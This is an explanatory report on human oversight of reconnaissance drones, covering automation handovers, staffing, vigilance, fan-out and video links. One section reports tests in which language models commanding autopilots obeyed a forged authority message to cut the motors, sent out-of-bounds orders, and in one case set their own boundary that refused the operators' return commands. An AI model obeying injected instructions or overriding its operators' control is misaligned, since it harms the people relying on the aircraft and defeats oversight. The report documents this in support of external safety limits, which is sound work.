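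A good compromise is a camera sweep that the operator can interrupt, though the handover introduces errors of its own. *FleetScape* (2026), on supervising fleets of drones, lists such changes of control among the most demanding moments in the job. Operators who have had little to do step in late, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Mode errors also occur, when the system behaves differently from what the operator expects. For example, an operator may believe the camera is holding on a door when it has resumed its sweep, and report that nobody came out.

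Letting software mark objects is tempting because it can score every frame and people can't. In the study by Sautenkov and colleagues, a small model scored a frame every 16 metres, and the operator received 37 marked frames in a typical mission. In the typical wildfire mission, 57% of the marked frames showed the fire, and in the typical oil-spill mission, 95% showed the slick. An operator can reject false alarms but can't catch an incident in frames they never receive. In six failed missions, the drone flew over the incident and the software reported nothing. A crew that delegates marking should therefore keep the whole recording and check a sample of unmarked frames. It should also limit the software to marks such as "vehicle" and leave "hostile" to a person.

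Keeping a camera on a moving car is tedious, and software can do it more steadily than a person with a joystick. But a person should choose whom to follow, start each track and set a time limit, because an hour of surveillance intrudes on someone who may have done nothing, and the watchers may come to see a suspect simply because they have been watching. Tracking software typically fails by switching to the wrong object. If two white vans pass under a bridge, for example, it may follow the wrong one on the far side, and every later report will describe a stranger. The picture stays smooth, so the operator may not notice the error. The software should therefore drop the track when the object disappears and ask the operator to confirm the target again.

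The drone measures its position, the time and the camera's direction, and it can send these with the picture at once, since delay only makes them less useful. A label such as "mortar team" is an interpretation, and if it goes out automatically, a commander may act on it before anybody has looked at the image. But if a person must also approve every routine message, the queue grows, and soldiers may encounter a truck before they receive the report about it. Sending the picture immediately and holding the label for review avoids both problems, provided that recipients can see which labels a person has checked.

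### Who chooses the altitude

Even a flying decision can contain a moral one. Steen and colleagues suppose that the drone's software scores each option for the safety of the mission's own troops (*t*), the feelings of local people (*p*) and the drone's ability to return (*r*). It then adds the scores with weights:

*u* = 5*t* + 3*p* + *r*

Flying high scores 2 for the troops, 0 for local people and 2 for the drone's return. Flying low also scores 2 for the troops, but it scores −2 for local people because it may upset the village, and 1 for the return because the drone is slightly less likely to get home.

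- High: 5 × 2 + 3 × 0 + 2 = 12
- Low: 5 × 2 + 3 × (−2) + 1 = 5

The drone flies high. The large weight on the troops' safety did not affect this choice, because both options score 2 on it. Flying high leads by twice the weight on local people plus the weight on the return, so with these scores it has the higher total under any positive weights. This makes the choice of weights look harmless.

The sum looks harmless because it leaves out the main reason to fly low, which is a sharper picture. Suppose the designer adds a term for image detail with a weight of 4, and scores flying high 0 and flying low 2. The total for flying high stays at 12, the total for flying low rises to 13, and the drone descends over the village. If someone then raises the weight on local people from 3 to 4, the total for flying low falls to 11 and the drone stays up, though nothing on the ground has changed. With these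 scores, the drone descends whenever the weight on detail exceeds the weight on local people by more than half a point, so whoever sets the two weights decides how much fear to accept in exchange for a better view.

The scores also depend on judgement. If haze would make a high drone miss an ambush, someone might score the troops' safety at 0 for flying high, and flying low would then win by 5 to 2 in the original sum. A sharper picture may also protect the villagers by preventing a wrong label, so people can disagree even about whether a term should be positive or negative.

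Steen and colleagues call the example a gross simplification and say that the weights must correspond to the mission's rules of engagement and to the values of both the soldiers' country and the host country. A named officer should approve the weights, and the drone should record which ones it used. Some concerns should be fixed limits instead of weights. For example, the drone should keep a minimum height over houses however good the view would be from lower down, because in a weighted sum enough image detail will always outweigh any amount of distress. Borders should also be fixed limits, since conflicts have escalated after trespass. Software can safely calculate the weighted sum within limits that people have set.

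### Orders in plain language

Large language models, the software behind chatbots, can now turn the crew's intention into waypoints, which until recently a person had to do. Feng, Snoussi and colleagues trained a model to translate typed commands into code for a simulated drone (*Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments*, 2026). *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes TypeFly, a system that restricts the model to a small command language with instructions such as take off, move, rotate and sense. The restriction cuts the time to write a plan to under half a second and limits what the model can order when it makes a mistake.

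Ramos Silva and Burke went further and let eleven models command standard autopilots directly. In simulation, on one of the two autopilots tested, eight of the models completed at least 90% of the short missions, such as flying a square or returning to launch. The models did much worse on a long survey of sixteen waypoints, where six of nine scored trials failed, although a plain script flew a 37.8-minute mission to the end. The plan existed only in the model's running conversation. The tools reported progress on the whole mission but had information only on the current leg, and the models acted on those reports. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the component that holds the plan should also report progress on it. They judged every trial from flight data rather than the model's own account, and a crew would be wise to do the same.

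They also treated the model as an untrusted commander and had separate software check each order against a boundary. In 110 trials, they told the models to fly the aircraft 50 kilometres away. The models declined in 48 and sent the command in 62, and the software blocked every one. They then sent the models a forged message that claimed special authority and ordered them to cut the motors. One model did so in all ten trials with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and refused every time with reasoning on. This comparison covers only one model, but it is reason enough to keep the limits where the model can't change them. Another model flew the aircraft to a hospital, drew its own boundary around the hospital and switched the boundary on. The system then refused every command that would have brought the aircraft home.

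Sautenkov and colleagues divided the work the same way after a model in an early version of their system silently rescaled the coordinates and shifted every route, so they moved the routing into fixed code. A commander can reasonably state a task in a sentence, because "check the houses" is what the commander actually wants. The crew should still set the boundary and see the resulting route on a map. In Ramos Silva and Burke's real flights, which took place in a netted cage, a safety pilot could also override the model by radio.

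### After a lost link

A crew can choose how far to delegate the other functions, but after a lost link the drone acts without them. They therefore have to decide before take-off what it will do and give it that instruction. The section on getting imagery to the ground covers the causes and warning signs of a failing link.

A drone that loses contact can return to its launch point, as the peace-mission drone does. This saves the aircraft and its recording and is a sensible default in that setting. Near a front line, though, a drone that flies straight home can lead an observer to the crew, and a direct path may cross an area that the outward route avoided. Circling and trying to reconnect suits a brief interruption but uses battery. Carrying on completes the survey, and Ramos Silva and Burke showed that an aircraft can continue its mission while the program that ordered it is disconnected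 for four minutes. But nobody can call off a disconnected drone if a funeral procession enters the street below. Landing at once may put the aircraft among people or hand its recordings to whoever finds it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) expects emergency procedures to account for nearby buildings, aircraft and living beings, and a drone can do this only if somebody has planned for them.

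If the link drops, the crew's likely mistake is to misjudge what the drone will do. They may send a second drone into its path, or take the controls when the link returns without noticing that the first is still flying itself home. A written instruction for each leg of the flight prevents most of these errors. It should specify how long the drone waits for the link, where it goes next, at what height, and at what battery charge it stops waiting.

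### A drone that flies with no contact

Some drones have no contact with the ground for the whole flight, because of jamming or failed communications. *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) examines this case, using an unarmed military surveillance drone as its example. It builds on the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, which Verdiesen and other colleagues had designed for autonomous weapons and which divides control into three layers and three phases.

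| Layer | Before the flight | During the flight | After the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: institutions | Political and military authorities set the mandate | **Gap:** no independent body oversees the drone | A review body can demand an explanation |
| Socio-technical: people using the drone | The crew sets the area and the rules | **Gap if the drone flies alone:** nobody directs its actions | The crew explains what happened |
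| Technical: the drone itself | The drone receives its goal and limits | Its control system corrects its course | People can examine its records and imagery |

The governance layer has a gap even when a person is flying the drone, because armed forces supervise their own operations as they happen and outsiders usually review them later. A gap opens in the middle layer when people set the goal and the drone chooses the means, since the operator no longer has the continuous control that would normally fill it.

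To deal with both gaps, Verdiesen and colleagues adapt the Glass Box, a method that Andrea Aler Tubella and others published in 2019. It checks a system's inputs and outputs without examining its internal workings. This is practical because manufacturers often keep their software secret, and the people responsible may be unable to read it anyway.

The method has two stages. In the interpretation stage, people turn a value into norms, and each norm into testable requirements. For example, lawfulness requires following flight rules, and one test is whether the drone stays below a maximum height. In the observation stage, they test each requirement and report any violation, which leads to a review. The norms depend on the place and purpose, so a unit has to repeat the first stage whenever either changes.

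Verdiesen and colleagues work with three norms from existing Dutch military practice: avoid restricted zones, avoid jamming threats, and stay inside the assigned area. In their simulated procedure, the planner first checks that there is a map and that the weather will let the camera record. If a boundary is unknown, the planner asks for it before going on. Only when all three norms are satisfied does the software calculate a path, which then goes to someone for approval. After the flight, people compare the actual path with the plan and with the norms, and write any violation into the debrief report. A unit could turn the norms into checks like these:

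| Norm | Check before the flight | Check after the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid restricted zones | Are the boundaries current, and do the route and the return path both keep clear of them? | Did the recorded track cross a boundary that was in force at the time, and for how long? |
| Avoid jamming threats | Does the route stay outside the estimated reach of known jammers, and what will the drone do if it meets another? | Where did the drone lose its navigation signal, and does the threat map show a jammer there? |
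| Stay in the assigned area | Has the crew loaded the right area, and is there room to turn inside it? | Did the drone leave, and did a fault, the wind or the plan take it out? |

The procedure narrows the gaps but does not close them. Verdiesen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can see a violation as it happens or stop it. This is easier to accept for a drone that only films than for a weapon, because people can still judge the imagery before anyone acts on it. But any harm from the flight itself, such as frightening a village, has already happened by the time the review starts.

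The three norms also concern only where the aircraft went. A drone can stay inside its area and film a courtyard beyond it, so a unit that cares about privacy needs a separate check on where the camera pointed. The norms would not detect a useless search either, since the five simulated missions that placed no waypoint near the incident could have passed all three checks. Verdiesen and colleagues leave extending the method to privacy and vaguer norms for future work.

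A badly worded requirement can also let a violation through. Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagines an armed drone that must be 99% confident that the people in front of it belong to an enemy group. It meets the requirement with three people, but a later review finds that their scores were 97%, 100% and 100%, and that the software had tested only the average. A unit that checks only a drone's average distance from a restricted zone would make the same mistake, since the drone could cross the zone and still pass.

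The procedure has had little testing. In Verdiesen's thesis it was still a simulation, and she left it to others to ask drone experts whether the steps match real missions. The procedure also relies on the drone's records. If an enemy deceives the navigation system, the drone will log a track that looks correct. Ramos Silva and Burke list the unsigned log as a weakness of their own system because it makes tampering harder to detect. If the drone never comes back, the reviewers have only the plan to work from.

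## Staffing the ground crew

A ground crew has to do any work it does not hand over to the drone, day and night. One person has to watch the imagery while another answers the radio. Staffing means dividing this work into positions and finding people who can fill them without missing things.

### Five people for one seat

Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes about five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time worker covers about 1,800 of them after weekends, leave and sickness. A crew of two soldiers with one drone and one tablet therefore becomes a team of ten if it has to watch a village day and night. If each person also spends 200 hours a year on courses, each seat takes about five and a half people.

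Published figures for the large American drones allow a check on this arithmetic. In *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), the research organisation RAND estimated that one round-the-clock patrol by a Reaper or its smaller predecessor, the Predator, could take up to 192 people. The graphic in The Guardian divides the jobs slightly differently and totals 212.

| Job | RAND | The Guardian |
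|---|---|---|
| Pilots flying the mission | 10 | 10 |
| Sensor operators | 10 | 10 |
| Mission coordinators | 5 | 10 |
| Other mission staff, including maintenance | 24 | 24 |
| Take-off and landing crew, mostly maintenance | 59 | 63 |
| Video analysts | 30 | 30 |
| Signals intelligence analysts | 23 | 12 |
| Other staff at the analysis sites | 31 | 53 |
| Total | 192 | 212 |

About a fifth of RAND's total, thirty video analysts and ten sensor operators, mainly watch the imagery. Maintenance alone takes 75 people. These are maximum figures, and a second patrol needs fewer people than the first because crews in the same building can share support staff.

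RAND's five mission coordinators are exactly enough to fill one seat around the clock. Its thirty video analysts cover the seven seats of the Air Force's official video crew, which is only 4.3 people a seat. Each analyst would have to work about 2,040 hours a year, or some 46 hours a week if leave, illness and courses took up eight weeks. RAND found that most sites actually ran crews of three or four, in which one analyst watched the video continuously, another person talked to the pilot and the troops on the ground, and a supervisor oversaw them both.

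A small drone needs far fewer people, but still more than a pilot. CSIS counts three to six people for a single strike by a first-person-view drone, which its pilot steers by live video. Each drone in the group has a pilot, an operator watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to strike. An unarmed flight has no explosive to prepare, but someone still has to change batteries and repair the aircraft. Three to six people cover one mission, and filling those roles around the clock would take 15 to 30.

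RAND also calculated how many analysts the Air Force would need if the supply of video grew and the staffing rules stayed the same. The Air Force had begun to fit Reapers with wide-area cameras, which film several square kilometres at once and provide ten or more video windows. A later model was expected to provide 65. Under those plans, the number of video streams would rise from fewer than 60 to about 3,900 by 2015. At thirty analysts for each stream, the Air Force would have needed 117,000 people to watch video, a third of its active-duty strength.

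RAND called this a fictitious "scare number", and minimum crews would have cut it roughly in half. The exercise showed that keeping a fixed crew on every stream was unsustainable. RAND recommended assigning each crew to an area instead of an aircraft, and having someone sort the incoming video by urgency so that analysts went where they were most needed.

Small units now face the same staffing problem. A former battalion operations officer in the 82nd Airborne Division writes in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute that one processor at a launch site could take in up to twenty sensor feeds. Keeping one person on each feed around the clock would take a hundred people. No battalion will provide them, so most of the feeds will go unwatched most of the time, even with software to help. The unit should at least decide who chooses which feeds go unwatched.

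### How long a watcher stays sharp

Assigning someone to watch the imagery does not guarantee that they will notice what it shows. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test for the Royal Air Force to find out why radar operators missed echoes on long anti-submarine patrols. A pointer moved round a blank clock face in one-second steps, and at rare, irregular moments it jumped two steps instead of one. Volunteers watched for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. In results Mackworth published in 1948, detection had dropped by roughly a tenth after the first half-hour and continued to fall, though more slowly, until the end. This decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, largely disappeared when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

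*Flexibility Versus Expertise* (Hollock, 2017), a staff-college paper by a US Air Force major, describes flights on which a drone stays over one place for a whole shift and nothing significant happens. The analyst still has to keep watching for any change that matters.

RAND drew on research from British prisons for evidence on how well people monitor video. After several escapes in the early 1970s, the Home Office installed cameras around prison grounds, and researchers tested observers with staged footage of ordinary prison life that included occasional suspicious incidents, such as a prisoner studying an outer wall. With one screen, every observer caught every incident. With four or nine screens, they caught about 83%, and with sixteen, at most 64%. They most often missed brief incidents and those at the edge of the bank of screens.

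The prison researchers also compared viewing times and found that an hour was best. Performance fell in the second hour of a two-hour session, and half-hour sessions brought no measurable gain. Performance fell sooner among Mackworth's volunteers, probably because almost nothing happened on his clock, while the prison footage showed people moving about. An operator can probably watch a busy market well for an hour, and an empty farmyard at night for perhaps half that.

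People who supervise drones also lose focus when they have little to do. In 2013 the engineer Mary Cummings and three colleagues published a test in which volunteers spent four hours overseeing a group of simulated uncrewed vehicles that needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The volunteers were distracted for almost half of the time. The second-best performer was distracted for almost a third of the session but scored only 1% below the best. That person switched back to the screen often enough to catch what the automation needed. Checking back like this works when the system alerts the operator or leaves the problem on display, but an operator who looks away can miss a man who crosses a yard in four seconds.

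A unit with two analysts for each feed can work around these limits. One watches for half an hour while the other writes reports, and then they swap. Writing reports breaks the monotony, though it is not rest. Keeping this up all year takes ten people. The arrangement fits the crews that RAND described, which usually had two analysts per screen, with only one required to watch at a time.

A genuine second check takes more staff because both people have to watch the imagery. Suppose that each of two viewers would miss one incident in five. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same incident one time in twenty-five. In practice, their misses tend to overlap, because people who start together tire together and the same briefing has told both where to look. Staggering their watches by fifteen minutes helps, as does having the second viewer write down what they see before hearing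 the first viewer's opinion. A unit that cannot find five more people for this seat could use a second viewer only during the hours when somebody may act on the imagery.

The length of the whole shift matters as well as the length of each watch. Hollock reports that after 2012 most American sites cut the video crews' day from twelve hours to eight. An analyst who works 200 twelve-hour days a year puts in 2,400 hours, so staffing one seat around the clock takes 3.7 analysts. With eight-hour days, it takes 5.5. A commander who shortens the shift without adding about 50% more analysts has to give them fewer days off.

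The Air Force had reason to pay. Its analysts counted as deployed while living at home, Hollock writes, so they had no quiet period after a deployment, and some spent ten years or more in such units. She cites a 2012 study that found burnout rates similar to those of air traffic controllers and drone pilots, caused by tedium as well as overwork. The Air Force also sent doctors, psychologists and chaplains to the units. Burnout matters for oversight because many of the exhausted analysts did not re-enlist, and their replacements had yet to learn what normal activity looked like in that valley.

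### How many drones one person can supervise

An obvious way to save people is to give each of them more drones. Engineers estimate how far this can go with a number called fan-out. Suppose that a drone can fly for 120 seconds before it needs attention and then needs 30 seconds of it. While the first drone looks after itself, the operator has time for four others at 30 seconds each, which makes five in all:

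fan-out = time left alone ÷ time needing attention + 1 = 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5

Five drones at 30 seconds each fill the entire 150-second cycle, leaving the operator no slack. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell markedly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Three drones would keep this operator busy for 60% of each cycle and four for 80%, so a 70% limit would allow three.

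Cummings and Mitchell themselves arrive at a lower number by counting the time that drones spend waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is still working out what is wrong with it, because it is in a queue behind another drone, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. They count the first delay as part of the attention time and add the other two below the line:

fan-out = time left alone ÷ (time needing attention + waiting time) + 1

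With 20 seconds of waiting, the example becomes 120 ÷ 50 + 1 = 3.4, or three whole drones.

They tested the idea in a simulation in which each person supervised four armed aircraft that mostly flew themselves. Counting the waiting time cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and the largest part of the waiting came from operators who had not noticed a problem. Even in a highly automated version, where people stepped in only for exceptions, the cut was 36%. A 36% cut would reduce the original five drones to 3.2, close to the worked example. A 67% cut would leave fewer than two, which at these timings means each drone waits about two and a half minutes.

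Cummings and Mitchell warn that even the corrected formula sets an upper limit and does not predict what a given person can handle. They also point out that operators lose track of their vehicles through boredom as well as overload, so automation that lets drones run unattended for longer may also lengthen the wait when one needs help. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, finds the older fan-out models too optimistic, in part because their variables mix the robot's abilities with the person's behavior.

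The *FleetScape* trial shows how a good fan-out figure can mislead. Its formula gave 10.6 drones per person. Six experienced pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, in seven-minute runs. The researchers paused each run to ask about the state of the drones, and the average score fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Coverage rose, however, from about 200 inspection points with five drones to 380 with ten and 480 with fifteen. A manager who looked only at coverage would choose fifteen, even though the pilots were losing track of which drones were in trouble. One pilot called five comfortable and said he would fly fifteen only in a simulator.

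*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. In its field trial, held in November 2021 at an army training town in Kentucky, two people took turns commanding a mixed swarm of small aircraft and ground robots, seeing the town only through a virtual-reality headset. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload throughout, partly from body measurements. The estimate frequently crossed the overload threshold, but only 3.2% of the 12,181 readings were above it. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams as saying that the overloads lasted "just for a few minutes at a time". The commanders still completed their missions.

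The commanders managed a hundred robots by directing them in groups. They gave an order such as "watch this building", and software picked suitable robots nearby, steered them around each other and replaced aircraft whose batteries ran low. The fan-out calculation assumes independent vehicles that each need separate attention. If the commander divides attention among six groups, controlling a hundred robots no longer looks impossible. According to IEEE Spectrum, older theories and Adams's own early work had predicted that a person's workload would climb with every added robot.

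The commanders in the trial also didn't have to interpret images, which is the hardest part of reconnaissance. Printed square codes on walls and boxes stood in for fighters, civilians and bombs. A robot's camera read each code and software looked up what it meant, so nobody had to decide whether a man was carrying a shovel or a rifle. The trial is good evidence that one person can direct the movements of many drones, but it provides little evidence of how many images that person can interpret.

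Somebody must constantly watch live video of a house that may come under attack, so in the formula the time left alone is zero and the fan-out is one. This agrees with the prison tests, where people caught everything only when they had a single screen. A unit may reasonably give one pilot four drones that fly themselves, but it still needs four people to watch the four live pictures. If it has only two watchers, it should fly two drones or accept that it will have to search the other recordings afterwards.

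A momentary overload is also more harmful in reconnaissance than one would expect from the 3.2% figure, because workload tends to peak when several things happen at once, which is when a commander is most likely to ask what the drone can see.

### Trained on stills, working on video

In 2014 the new commander of the Air Force's main analysis wing told his people that he wanted them to be world-class analysts. One of them answered that this was impossible, adding, "I have too many things I'm supposed to be an expert on." Hollock opens with this exchange in arguing that the service trained its video analysts for a different job.

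By her count, it took about 44 weeks to train an analyst. A new analyst spent nearly 23 weeks at technical school and three more learning the Air Force's analysis network. The analyst then practiced at their own site for up to three months on still images from high-flying aircraft. Only the last four to six weeks covered video, mostly on live missions beside an instructor. After that, the analyst might watch nothing but video for years, yet still had to requalify on still images every 18 months.

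The promotion exam also favored analysts who did strategic work, such as studying satellite images. It drew on a training plan with 103 tasks for them and 21 for analysts supporting units in the field. Hollock describes a deployed sergeant who had worked only on drone video. After his shift, he sat with a satellite-imagery team to learn enough for the test. He was promoted, but he had spent his rest hours on a skill his job did not use.

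Still-image analysts and video analysts both need to tell a truck from a tank and notice what has changed, but they differ mainly in how much time they have. A still-image analyst receives pictures one by one, looks up the history of the place and asks colleagues before writing a report. A video analyst supporting troops may have seconds to tell an armed aircraft's pilot that there could be a civilian in the picture. Analysts who spend months on still images learn to be careful but get no practice in telling a pilot to wait over a live channel.

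Hollock finds more arguments for a separate video career track than against it. She reports that commanders very rarely used their freedom to move analysts between jobs, though losing that freedom is the usual objection to a separate track. She also points to the Air Force's targeting specialists, who had already split off. A senior sergeant told her he had thought that split unnecessary but had changed his mind. Her evidence comes from four interviews and the training rules, and she did not test whether specialists make fewer mistakes. The Air Force has since moved its analysts into mixed teams that draw on any source, where broad skills are more useful than they were in 2017. The case for more practice on live video before anyone works alone still holds.

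### Extra duty or career

In the US Army, most drone operators have been soldiers with another main job. The officer from the 82nd Airborne argues in his Modern War Institute article that this no longer works and asks for a career field of "tactical autonomous systems specialists" inside combat units. He writes that flying is becoming the easy part. The specialist would check the software's most urgent detections, spot false alarms and notice when the software's performance has declined. Officers would need enough technical knowledge to know when to overrule it. He draws on his own deployment and on lessons from Ukraine and gives no figures comparing specialists with part-timers, but he fairly describes the work left to soldiers who supervise the software. Soldiers who fly a drone twice a month will not learn its recurring mistakes, such as taking a particular kind of haystack for a bunker.

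Modern War Institute's *Want to Maximize Drone Integration in Close Combat?*, by three officers of the 101st Airborne Division, proposes a drone specialist who is first an infantryman. In a training exercise, one battalion of their brigade formed four-man teams that could walk long distances, hide underground and keep a drone in contact beyond the line of sight. The officers concluded that nobody could learn this on top of a rifleman's ordinary duties. They would keep simple flights as a common skill and reserve the specialist for the hardest work.

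They answer four objections. To the objection that technology changes too fast for a fixed trade, they reply that the Army defines its mortar specialists by their task, not by the model of mortar they use. They find it harder to dismiss the argument that adding a drone section to each battalion would be enough. A section provides posts, they say, but not a school, a certificate or a reason to stay in the job. The certificate matters most for oversight, because a commander who receives a report from a stranger needs some idea of what that stranger can distinguish in the imagery.

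The Army has created a drone specialty, known as 15X, in its aviation branch. According to Nieberg (2026), in *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*, more than 250 soldiers had graduated from the 15-week course by the end of August, and the officer in charge of training expected 770 by the end of the year. Students learn to assemble, repair and fly drones of many sizes, including against a mock enemy. The officer described the aim as a "jack of all trades". Nieberg hardly mentions training in reading imagery, although in a small unit the person flying is often also the analyst.

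The Army plans to have between two and three thousand of these soldiers. At five people to a seat, that would fill 400 to 600 seats round the clock across the whole service, and the same soldiers also do the repairs. Most small drones will therefore stay with people who have another job. *The Dawn of the Drone Wars*, from MOAA, an association of American military officers, reports that the basic Army and Marine courses last a week or more and that officials think a few hours are enough for a basic grasp. Ukraine, by contrast, has more than thirty schools and centres for drone operators. A few hours may well be enough to learn to launch a quadcopter and bring it back. A commander whose operators have had a week's training can reasonably ask them to report what they see, such as "two people, one vehicle, moving north", and leave somebody with more practice to judge whether it is hostile.

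## Getting usable imagery to the ground

An operator can accurately report "two people, one vehicle, moving north" only if the picture is sharp enough to distinguish two people, the position data puts them on the right road, and the video is recent enough that they are still there. The screen can look normal even when one of these conditions isn't met.

### From the sensor to the screen

The sensor turns light or heat into a grid of numbers many times a second. A computer on the aircraft compresses these frames, adds data on the time, the aircraft's position and the camera's direction, and passes everything to a radio. The ground control station needs a matching radio to receive the signal.

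A line-of-sight link runs straight from the drone to an antenna on the ground, so the curve of the earth limits its range. Over flat country, the limit in kilometres is about 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the drone's and antenna's heights in metres. With an antenna 2 metres up, that gives about 47 kilometres for a drone at 100 metres and 230 for one at 3,000 metres. Hills and trees shorten the range, so a crew that lowers its drone to get sharper imagery may lose the link.

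Larger aircraft can send their video through a satellite instead. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 kilometres up, so the signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach the ground, and a command to the camera takes just as long to go back.

Video and flight commands often share one link, but STANAG 4586, NATO's standard for drone control systems, notes that they may use separate ones. With separate links, either can fail while the other still works, so a crew may receive clear video from an aircraft that no longer responds to commands.

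The ground control station decodes the video, shows it to the crew and passes it on. *Capabilities Assessment and Employment Recommendations for Full Motion Video Optical Navigation Exploitation* (Coffman, 2015), a thesis by a US Marine Corps intelligence officer, describes the usual American arrangement. The aircraft transmits to any properly configured receiver within range, which may belong to an infantry squad. The unit that flies it also relays the video over a classified network to analysts and to whoever requested the flight. Several people may therefore watch the same house by different routes, each with its own delay and picture quality.

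### Fitting the picture through the link

Video straight from the sensor is far too big for most radios. A 1080-line frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, and each pixel takes 24 bits, eight each for red, green and blue. At 30 frames a second:

1,920 × 1,080 × 24 × 30 = 1.49 billion bits a second

A link that carries 5 megabits a second can send 1/300 of the raw video data. That leaves about 21 kilobytes for each frame, or less than a tenth of a bit per pixel.

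Better cameras make imagery harder to transmit because they produce more data. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *The VEC500 and 4K 60fps Compression in Defense Applications*, which promotes a maker of video encoders, a 4K camera running at 60 frames per second produces roughly 10 gigabits per second, while many tactical links carry less than 300 megabits per second. Sending that video over such a link would require compression of more than 30 to 1, even if the link carried nothing else.

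The encoder on the aircraft first reduces the colour data. The eye notices fine differences in brightness more readily than in colour, so the usual format keeps the brightness of every pixel but only one colour reading for each two-by-two block of pixels. According to the Range Commanders Council's *Digital Motion Imagery Compression Best Practices Guide* (2012), written for American military test ranges, this step discards half of the data. The encoder still has to compress the rest by about 150 to 1.

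A video encoder reduces the amount of data to send by dividing each frame into small blocks and dropping the finest detail in each. It also sends a complete frame only now and then, and describes the frames in between by how they differ from their neighbours. This saves a lot of data because most of the ground in a drone's video stays the same from one frame to the next. But when the radio loses part of the data, the error can stay on the screen until the next complete frame. Some encoders also describe a frame by reference to a later one, which saves even more data but makes the viewer's software wait for the later frame. The Range Commanders Council expects little use for that method in live video because of the delay.

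Whether 300 to 1 is too much compression depends on the encoder and the scene. US DOD's *Implementation Convention (IC) 1 for Unmanned System Interoperability Profile (USIP) 1* (2008) gives 10 megabits a second as the normal rate for high-definition video in H.264, a common compression format, with a range of 5 to 20. A 5-megabit link is therefore at the bottom of the range. The document lists the normal rate as a ratio of 80 to 1, but that implies an original rate of 800 megabits a second, so the ratio seems to be calculated after the encoder has dropped part of the colour. The newer H.265 format needs roughly half the bits for similar quality, so the 2008 rates are higher than a new encoder needs.

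The Range Commanders Council points out that grass, shrubs, trees and shimmering water take many more bits to encode than plain sky, as does electronic noise. On a link of fixed capacity, the picture gets worse as the scene gets busier, so a demonstration over a runway is a poor guide to how the same drone will perform over an orchard. Panning also takes more bits because every block of the image changes, and the picture may break up just when the operator is searching.

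The data rate from air to ground can also change dramatically over short periods, according to *H.264 Format/Bitrate/Quality Tradeoff Study* (Kopansky, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2010). An encoder set for the link's highest rate will overrun it when the rate drops, so the crew needs either a cautious setting or an encoder that adjusts itself and shows them when it has done so.

### The data sent with the video

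Metadata are the readings that let viewers place full-motion video on a map. To draw the outline of the camera's view, the mapping company Esri requires the time, the aircraft's heading, pitch and roll, the camera's latitude, longitude and altitude, the width of its view, and three angles for its direction relative to the aircraft. Software uses these readings and a terrain model to calculate where the camera's line of sight meets the ground.

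STANAG 4609, the NATO standard for this kind of video, is a short agreement that adopts a much longer American document, the Motion Imagery Standards Profile. The Motion Imagery Standards Board, an American body, maintains the underlying standards for both the United States and NATO. *Digitální zobrazování pohybu* (2023), from the Czech defence standards office, Úřad pro obrannou standardizaci, confirms that the fifth edition of STANAG 4609 uses the profile's 2019 version. The profile has since reached a version dated June 2025, according to *Standards baseline*, a list from the software project stanag4609, so a buyer whose supplier promises "STANAG 4609 compliance" should ask which edition.

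Coffman lists the board's minimum requirements. The video must be digital and use an approved form of compression, it must carry a minimum set of metadata, and the metadata must not be "burned in", meaning drawn onto the picture. Burned-in numbers hide part of the scene, and a map program can't use them directly. A photograph of a monitor has the same weakness because it doesn't carry the metadata.

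Metadata can be accurate but out of sync with the video. In 2008 the US DOD found this problem in nearly all systems, with readings generated at different rates and not attached to every frame. ImpleoTV (2025), which sells software for this kind of video, distinguishes metadata that is only loosely synchronized with the video from metadata tied to individual frames by a time stamp. The difference matters most when the camera is moving. A camera that pans at 5 degrees a second from 3,000 metres away sweeps across about 260 metres of ground each second, so a half-second mismatch puts the marker about 130 metres from the object on the screen. An operator should let the camera settle before reading off a position.

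A small angle error has a similar effect. If the aircraft's compass is wrong by one degree, the calculated position is about 52 metres off at that distance, and the display may still show its coordinates to five decimal places.

At the time of Coffman's thesis, Marines had two ways to get an object's position from video. Specialists could process a still frame with special software, which was slow. The sensor operator could also call out the position at the centre of the view, which was quick but included the error in the aircraft's position and covered only one object at a time. Coffman examined a third way, a program from the research organisation MITRE that calculates positions from how objects shift between frames as the aircraft moves. It lets users mark points in live video, and he recommended giving it to others besides intelligence specialists.

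### Using another force's drone

STANAG 4609 lets an ally read the video, and STANAG 4586 covers how the ally's ground control station works with the drone. Its third edition defines five levels of interoperability:

| Level | What the other force can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the imagery and its metadata indirectly, through somebody else |
| 2 | Receive them directly from the aircraft |
| 3 | Control and monitor the camera or other payload |
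| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except for launch and recovery |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery |

The levels are independent, so a force can control the camera without controlling the aircraft. An agreement can also allow only control or only monitoring at levels 3 to 5.

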